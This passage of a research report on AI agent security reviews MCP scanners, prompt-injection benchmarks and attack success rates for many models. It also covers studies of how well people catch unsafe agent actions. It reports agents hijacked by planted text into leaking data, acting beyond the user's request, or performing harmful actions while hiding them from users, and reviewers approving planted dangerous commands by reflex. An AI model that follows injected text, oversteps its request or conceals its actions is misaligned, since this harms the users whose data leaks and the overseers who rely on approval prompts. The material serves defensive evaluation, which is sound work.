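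Most firms would run a published MCP scanner rather than build a research system like these, and the result would depend heavily on which scanner they chose. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran eight scanners on 37,288 working servers. Of these servers, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner, but none were flagged by all eight.

They measured agreement between pairs of scanners by dividing the number of servers both flagged by the number at least one flagged, and the average was 15.66%. When the scanners also had to agree on the type of risk, the average fell to about 6% for prompt injection and 3% for data leakage.

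Disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner is wrong, so Chen and colleagues examined alerts from 100 servers by hand. They also tested whether the scanners could find 10 publicly recorded flaws that affected 38 servers in the collection. One scanner, A.I.G, has a static and a dynamic mode, and we list them separately here.

| Scanner | Servers flagged | Correct alerts in the sample | Known vulnerable servers found |
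|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | 80.0% | 56 of 123 | 26 of 35 |
| A.I.G (dynamic) | 61.0% | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |
| Agent-Scan | 45.9% | 22 of 78 | 16 of 32 |
| A.I.G (static) | 43.3% | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
| mcp-armor | 40.6% | 12 of 59 | 4 of 21 |
| MCP-Scanner | 26.5% | 17 of 69 | 7 of 33 |
| nova-proximity | 8.8% | 19 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-gateway | 2.6% | 31 of 32 | 0 of 35 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 0.5% | 57 of 77 | 0 of 26 |

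Average precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 45.53% with every scanner weighted equally and 40% with all 685 alerts pooled. mcp-gateway looks excellent on precision alone, but it found none of the known vulnerable servers. The test of known flaws is small, however, and its 38 servers share only 10 flaws, so a scanner that recognises one flaw may get credit for several servers.

Many errors arise because scanners report a tool's capabilities as flaws. Some scanners check only the tool's description and schema. Chen and colleagues found leaked-credential alerts triggered only by a field named "token", which was left empty for the user to fill in. Scanners can also miss a flaw when it is in the code and the description is harmless.

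The set-up of a test can affect the results as much as the choice of scanner. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 0.5% of servers in Chen and colleagues' study. When Sun and colleagues used it for comparison, they changed its instructions to require a yes-or-no verdict and used a different model, and it wrongly flagged 56 of their 130 sound servers (43%). Cisco's MCP-Scanner was more stable, finding 21% of the known vulnerable servers in one study and 27% in the other.

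Scanners do better when they look for narrow patterns in the code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes a rule-based search for tools that pass arguments straight to dangerous functions, and 37 of 41 sampled results were correct. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compares a scanner with 414 results that one person labelled by hand. The scanner's precision was high for mistakes visible in the code's wording and low where the danger depends on how the program uses a function.

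Description scanners can also miss deliberately malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with manipulated descriptions. Scanners also disagree outside MCP. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings (38%) of add-on "skills" for OpenClaw agents.

### What each method cannot detect

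Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on their 273 servers. Between them, these flagged 198 servers, including 110 of the 118 on which ToFu found bugs. The other analysers' results weren't checked by hand in the same way, so the totals can't be used to rank the analysers. The cases where they differed are more informative.

| Method | What it needs | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
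| Static taint analysis | Source code and a list of sinks | Broken rules that involve no listed sink |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code and a working server | Flaws outside its three types, or that its agent fails to trigger |
| ChainFuzzer | Tool code and a working agent | Harm that involves no listed sink |
| ToFu | A tool that runs successfully | Flaws that need several calls, or that leave no trace at run time |
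| Description scanners | The server's list of tools | Flaws that appear only in the code |

ToFu's main obstacle was getting tools to run. About 63% of the servers that only the other analysers flagged failed to start, froze, or rejected every input before their main code ran. A server for Google Workspace had just one tool that worked without a Google account. Static analysis doesn't need to run the tools, and it can also find mistakes, such as a badly written filter, that a single test call may not expose.

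VIPER-MCP and ToFu also gave different results for tools designed to run code. VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed flaws in 11 of the 273 servers, but ToFu reported nothing on four of them. In all four, the tool was supposed to run code or commands supplied by the caller, and Sun and colleagues' own definition excludes such tools. Their validator evidently doesn't always apply this exclusion, so the absence of false alarms in their 130 sound servers is less reassuring.

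All of these methods could miss the flaw that lets a hostile email trigger a search for another customer's orders. VIPER-MCP doesn't cover database queries. If the database tool's description reads "runs an SQL query", a query for the wrong customer doesn't contradict it, so ToFu has no violation to report. ChainFuzzer tests database sinks, but the harmful query here is ordinary SQL. A tester could recognise the problem only by knowing which customer the account manager had asked about, and neither the code nor the description contains that information. If the description limited the tool to "orders for the current customer only", a tester would at least have a rule to check.

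### Whether a flaw counts before a model triggers it

ToFu calls tools directly, so a bug it finds doesn't show that an attacker could get a model to send the harmful value. Ananto and colleagues argue that such a bug is still a flaw. A tool, they say, should treat every argument that fits its schema as potentially hostile, and testers can establish separately how an attacker would deliver it. As support, they showed that six orchestration layers would execute a tool call that the model had merely copied from an attacker's text, because no software between the model and the tools checked whether the call should run.

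Sun and colleagues also require a test through a real agent, because static analysis alone can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw that way. Their taint analysis raised alerts on 48 of Ananto and colleagues' 273 servers, and the agent stage confirmed 11. A maintainer with only a few hours would reasonably start with those 11.

But a failed demonstration is weak evidence that a tool is safe. On one of the unconfirmed servers, VIPER-MCP's agent had tried only an ordinary public web address, while ToFu's direct calls showed that the tool also accepted forbidden ones. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of five models on the same 130 vulnerable servers, the result depended mostly on which models wrote and scored the tests. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, whichever model ran the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it triggered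 flaws in at most two, because the model refused to write the tests.

It is better to treat the flaw as something to repair, but not as a demonstrated attack. The developer of the quotation tool should restrict it to the shared folder even if the current model would never produce a request for the password file, because the firm may change models next month and the check is easy to add. A claim that outsiders can steal the firm's passwords needs evidence about every step of the attack, including the model's behavior.

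## Measuring whether outside text can steer an agent

To find out whether outside text can make a model send a harmful value to a tool, a tester has to run the agent, expose it to hostile text and record what it does. Most such tests follow a design that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*.

### How a test is built

Each test case combines a legitimate task, hostile text in a tool result, a forbidden outcome, and a program that checks whether that outcome occurred. For the furniture firm, the task could be to send a customer a list of its orders from last quarter. The tester plants instructions in the customer's email. The forbidden outcome is a message containing another customer's orders. After the run, one program searches the outbox for such a message, and another checks whether the customer received the right figures.

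AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Within each environment, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 97 tasks and 629 cases. The version described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) has over 900 cases.

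Debenedetti and colleagues used programs as judges because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack an LLM judge. The choice of judge can also greatly change the results. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, scored the same agents with both an LLM judge and executable tests. Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of tasks according to the LLM judge but only 37.5% according to the tests.

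A faulty test can also make an agent look safe. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test system with safeguards against three such faults:

- If the hostile text never reaches the agent, every attack fails and the agent gets a perfect score. The system therefore stops when it can't find the place where the text belongs.
- If the check looks only for the name of a tool, it counts legitimate calls as attacks. The furniture firm's assistant is supposed to send email, so the check has to examine the recipient and the contents.
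- If the environment lacks data that the legitimate task requires, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to the attack.

AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure to achieve it under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

### Why one score is not enough

AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Attack success rate = attack cases in which the forbidden outcome occurred ÷ all attack cases
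- Task success without attack = tasks completed with no hostile text present ÷ all tasks
- Task success under attack = attack cases in which the agent completed the user's task without harmful side effects ÷ all attack cases

An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of 0%, so a low rate alone does not show that an agent is secure. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in 2024, when weaker models often followed the hostile text but were not capable enough to achieve the attacker's goal. Evaluators can identify such agents by also measuring how often they complete their tasks when not under attack.

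Other agents work well until they encounter hostile text, then abandon the task. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of only 8.4%, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who only wanted to stop the furniture firm from answering its customers would therefore partly succeed.

Completing the task doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack, either. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with tool results designed to make it leak user data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time, yet task completion fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same could happen with a newer one. The account manager would see a correct reply and have no reason to suspect a leak.

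### What newer tests add

Researchers still use AgentDojo, but its tasks are short and the planted instructions are always hostile, so an agent could do well by ignoring every instruction from outside. Real outside text often contains instructions the agent should follow, such as a customer's request to send the invoice to a new department. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan.

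The position of the hostile text matters too. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied which tool result contained it. Cleaning only the first result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks, so a test that plants text only there could miss the other third. The study was small, with 460 trials on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku.

The largest extension is a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models, most released in 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

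In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. This makes the rates lower than they would be under AgentDojo's definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. The stricter definition is useful for studying human review, but the higher figure is more relevant to a firm that wants to know how often data would leave its systems.

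### How repeated attempts change the rate

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 independent attempts and 63% over 100. So a success rate that looks negligible for one email can be a serious risk if the attacker keeps trying.

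Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition. They can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Measured attack success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

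One likely reason for the gap is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. The attacker would actually succeed in only about 43% of scenarios, because more attempts don't help in the hard half. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from each failure may improve. Testers therefore need to measure success after several different numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

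### Results for models released in 2026

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some tests cover the model alone, while others include the product's safeguards, such as classifiers for detecting attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The technology site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the table, "not stated" means the published result doesn't specify whether safeguards were on.

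| Model and test | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | On | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | Not stated | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | Not stated | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, same attacks | Not stated | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, same attacks | Not stated | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
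| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | Not stated | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | Off | 1 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | On | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
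| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in the same card, while Astra's was a little under a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to attack, but differences in safeguards could explain some of the gap.

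The order of models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own tests: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was the easiest of the three to attack in those tests, but the most robust on the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card.

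The safeguards made a large difference for Opus 4.8 in web browsing, and a much smaller one for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to steer a screen-operating agent. A firm that builds its own assistant around the bare model can't assume it will get the lower rates measured with safeguards. It also can't apply a coding result to an assistant that reads email, since the same model went from 0% to 78.6% when the kind of agent changed.

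The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic ran in its own software. As with VIPER-MCP's 130 sound servers, a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even assuming the scenarios are a random sample of those the product will face. A zero on one benchmark therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully" solved (Fortune, 2025).

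Tests from outside the big laboratories have produced higher rates, though often on different models. *INFUSE* found an average of 19.6% per attack on models without added defences, and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists rates from 10.7% for Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also without added defences. The page gives one rate per model without the number of attempts, and an aggregator is weaker evidence than the original study.

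The LivePI totals also obscure how often attacks succeed through group chats. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026), all five models have an attack success rate of 100% when the hostile text arrives this way. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but all fifteen attacks would be unlikely to succeed if the true rate were much below 80%. A firm whose assistant reads group chats would learn more from these cases than from the total.

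### Why a fixed set of attacks can pass a weak defence

Suppose the furniture firm tests its assistant with 500 known attacks, then adds a filter that blocks the phrases they contain. The attack success rate falls to 0%, but an attacker could still get past the filter by rewording the email. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this problem when they published AgentDojo, which they designed so that researchers could add new attacks. Small changes in wording had large effects in their tests. Addressing the user by the wrong name cut the hostile text's success rate against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.2%, and an attacker who could try again would correct the name.

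Test results also depend on which model the attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and reran them on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5, so a tester who used only those attacks would have found Opus 4.5 apparently immune.

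In an adaptive test, a person or another model attacks the system and changes the attack in response to what the system does. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models by sending text, observing the response and revising the text. In a copy of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks could defeat defences whose reported attack success rates were 0%.

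Limiting attempts on the live product doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can practise elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then used the attack it developed on the real machine. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

Adaptive testing has a weakness when the developer also uses the attacker in training. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra. In its internal tests of indirect attacks, which also use GPT-Red, resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. This shows that the training worked against that kind of attacker, but a new attacker might find attacks that GPT-Red missed. If Astra's failure rate of 0.21% applied independently to each of 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about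 3%. Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%, though with different scenarios.

Developers are moving away from some fixed tests. OpenAI dropped two older test sets from the Astra card because nearly all recent models passed them, so the scores no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Anthropic now tests coding, computer use and web browsing separately against adaptive attackers, and runs a live bug bounty that rewards outside researchers for successful attacks.

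### What a low rate justifies

A low attack success rate is good evidence for choosing between models that faced the same attacks under the same conditions, but it doesn't give the probability that a real attack will succeed, because the rate depends heavily on who is attacking. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5% when Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt in the competition, including beginners' experiments. It was 2.5% for the selected attacks that had worked on at least one model, and 4.7% for a single attempt in the test that The Decoder reported. Participants also found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main competition.

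Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so the rates are too high in that respect. But they may be too low for more skilled attackers. In the GPT-Red result, such an attacker did far better than people in similar scenarios, which makes "upper bound" hard to accept.

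The risk also depends on the number of hostile messages. Suppose the furniture firm receives two hostile emails a day and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5. Over a year, 730 emails would produce about 1.5 successful attacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 77% if the attempts were independent. The firm might accept that risk if the worst outcome were a badly worded draft, but probably not if the assistant could send every customer's order history to a stranger. An attack success rate counts both outcomes equally unless the tester reports them separately, so the firm can't decide from the benchmark alone.

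The firm's main weakness is a database tool that works as well for the attack as for the legitimate task, and standard test cases may not resemble it. In AgentDojo, the tools required for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. The firm should therefore write some cases for its own assistant, starting with the customer's email and the database tool.

It should also rerun the cases after changing the model or its settings, because the effect of a setting is hard to predict. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on Kimi K2, letting the model reason before it answered lowered the attack success rate from 35% to 30%. But in Anthropic's browser test with safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was higher with reasoning (0.5%) than without it (zero).

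## Measuring how well people catch unsafe actions

When hostile text steers an agent, the approval step may be the last check before the action takes effect. The furniture firm could measure this check much as it measures the model, by counting failures. The account manager's catch rate is the number of harmful actions she refuses divided by the number that reach her screen. Few researchers have measured this rate for people who supervise agents. Researchers have more often measured how frequently people approve actions, or asked them how closely they look, but neither shows how many harmful actions get through.

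### Reviewing code and approving actions

Suppose the firm's developer uses a coding agent to write the quotation tool. When the agent finishes, he reviews its code, usually in a diff, which shows the changed lines. While the agent is working, he also approves actions it proposes, such as running a command, installing a library or reading a file.

A developer who misses a mistake in code can still find it later by rereading the code, running more tests or asking a colleague, but an unsafe action may leave nothing to review. For example, an agent can send a file of passwords to an outside server and still produce a flawless tool, so nobody who reviews the tool will discover the leak. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that developers approving an action must also predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work. To check that decision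 later, a developer needs a log of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in their survey logged or audited agents' actions.

An approval prompt may not give the reviewer enough information to predict what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script can look routine whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off.

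*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents as they work. The password example supports this, but whether an approval prompt provides that supervision depends on what people do when it appears.

### What developers say they inspect

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Half used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year. Respondents lived in 25 countries, but 64% were in the United States. The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded 380, mostly because people had answered too quickly, submitted duplicates or left the survey incomplete.

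For code, 63% of respondents compared the agent's output with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%) or another developer (21%).

Respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. An agent that had already read something sensitive could use one of those connections to send it out.

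Respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of these respondents, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

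Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

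A one-time survey can't explain these patterns. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt, and 57% of respondents said they watched it. Lack of time is another possible reason. Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

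All of this depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a harmless, familiar command at a glance can also be sensible, so the 64% reflects a habit, not how often people miss unsafe actions.

### Whether reviewers become less careful over time

Records of past reviews avoid the problem of memory. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that agents had submitted to public GitHub projects during 2025. They analyzed 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They sorted each person's reviews by date and split them at the midpoint.

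| Measure | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The remaining reviews, nearly 60% in both periods, contained comments without a verdict. Comments on specific lines also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, and the number of words fell by 28%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same.

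Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, where reviewers inspect less after many uneventful reviews. Alternatively, reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, or the agents may have improved, so that more approvals and fewer comments were the right response. The controls do less to distinguish these explanations than they first appear to.

The most informative control is code written by people. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of human pull requests and 30.7% of agents' pull requests. The approval rate for human pull requests had fallen to 29.1% by June, while the rate for agents had risen to 41.7% by July, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the rival explanation predicts both growing trust in agents and a rise in approval as their code improves.

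Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that experience accounted for the rise. This would count against the idea that agents simply improved. But the two effects are hard to separate, because each person's experience increases with the date and the median reviewer supplied only 17 reviews. The finding also wouldn't rule out learning, since people learn whom to trust through experience.

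The main evidence for habituation is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.556). Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had merely gained trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has less to write. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

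If reviewers had learned which agents to trust, approval should have risen for some agents and not for others. It rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, and hardly changed for Codex or Cursor. These differences are too uncertain to show whether reviewers learned this, because only 51 repeat reviewers covered Codex and 18 covered Cursor. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about 9 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. That fits a general change in habits better than learning which agents to trust, but this comparison is also small.

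The longer waiting time doesn't show whether reviewers became careless either, because it includes the hours a pull request spent in a queue. The steady size of the pull requests doesn't settle the question, because a change can have the same number of lines and fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a measure of the code's quality. If reviewers had become careless, a growing share of the changes they approved should have turned out to be defective. Without that figure, the study shows only that reviewers approved more and wrote less, and habituation remains a plausible explanation.

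### How often Claude Code users accept prompts

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The two figures may not cover comparable users or commands, so they don't establish a trend.

Anthropic suspects that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that users are willing to refuse. However, people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

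A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

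Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is possible, but the main reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues' respondents likewise intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already sent the file.

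### Why an approval rate cannot show missed harm

An illustration with invented numbers makes the problem clearer. A developer sees 50 prompts a day, one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and he catches 60% of the harmful ones. The expected number of misses per working day is:

50 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02

He therefore misses about one harmful action every 50 working days. If he refuses only the harmful actions he catches, he approves 99.94% of all prompts. A colleague who approves every prompt without reading it misses about one harmful action every 20 working days. Her miss rate is two and a half times his, but their approval rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points. In real data, a few refusals for unrelated reasons would hide that difference.

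By the same calculation, the careful developer sees a harmful prompt only about once a month, after roughly a thousand harmless ones, so he gets little practice at catching them. If he misses one and nothing visibly breaks, he won't find out.

### Why attention falls

Psychologists and engineers studied this situation long before LLMs. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the hard task of monitoring a system they no longer operate. The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching the remaining failures. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, which is called automation complacency, and that this gets worse when they have other work to do. A developer who approves commands while thinking about his own code is in the same position.

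People can also habituate to a repeated warning, paying less attention to it simply because it is familiar. This process is separate from complacency, though both could affect the same approval step. Complacency should lessen after the agent visibly fails, because the person then has a reason to doubt it. Habituation could continue even when the person distrusts the agent, because every prompt still looks the same.

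Complacency can be rational, because checking takes time and on most days finds nothing. But developers judge how much checking is worthwhile from the failures they notice, which leaves out the ones they miss.

### Experiments that plant something for people to catch

Researchers can directly measure how often reviewers miss problems by planting one and recording who notices it. Few such experiments have been done with agents so far. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most research on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

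Two experiments planted unsafe or unrequested actions in an approval step. Anthropic ran one with paid testers of Claude Code, and Yan (2026) ran the other with people who had no professional software background (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In a third experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent whose code sometimes contained planted defects (*Looks Fine to Me*).

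| Experiment | What people had to catch | How often they caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Yan | Seven actions nobody had asked for, among 18 | About 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A defect in code that had passed its automatic checks | 39% (28 of 71) |

#### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the low result.

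The study's setting may have affected the result. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so approving a destructive command put none of their own files at risk, and they may have been more careless than they would be at work. They also didn't know the project, whereas developers working in their own code might recognise a command that doesn't belong. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most approval prompts with an automatic classifier that it sells as part of the product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

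Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence that people review commands less accurately with repetition. But unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline could come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more prompts.

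#### Actions nobody asked for

Yan's participants who had to approve each action individually let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The study's design may explain why they did much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described actions in plain language, and participants had judged examples beforehand. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so attentive participants would soon have expected more, unlike a developer who sees one harmful prompt a month.

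The two results also measure different things. An action outside the request isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have approved one because they thought it useful. Still, session length can't fully explain the missed actions. Another group, which set general rules in advance, saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but let through more overreach, about 60%. People approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through in that group.

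#### Defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues studied code review, where people can take their time and run tests. Each participant completed six short Python tasks, two of which contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. In one task, the agent's code for a billing total ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

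In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the checks. Many of these efforts couldn't have worked, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. To find the billing defect by testing, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

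Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in people who checked the recorded steps of a computer-use agent. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

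Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than others. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%.

The order of the tasks allows a small test of complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. This fits the idea that a single success restores trust, but the 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%).

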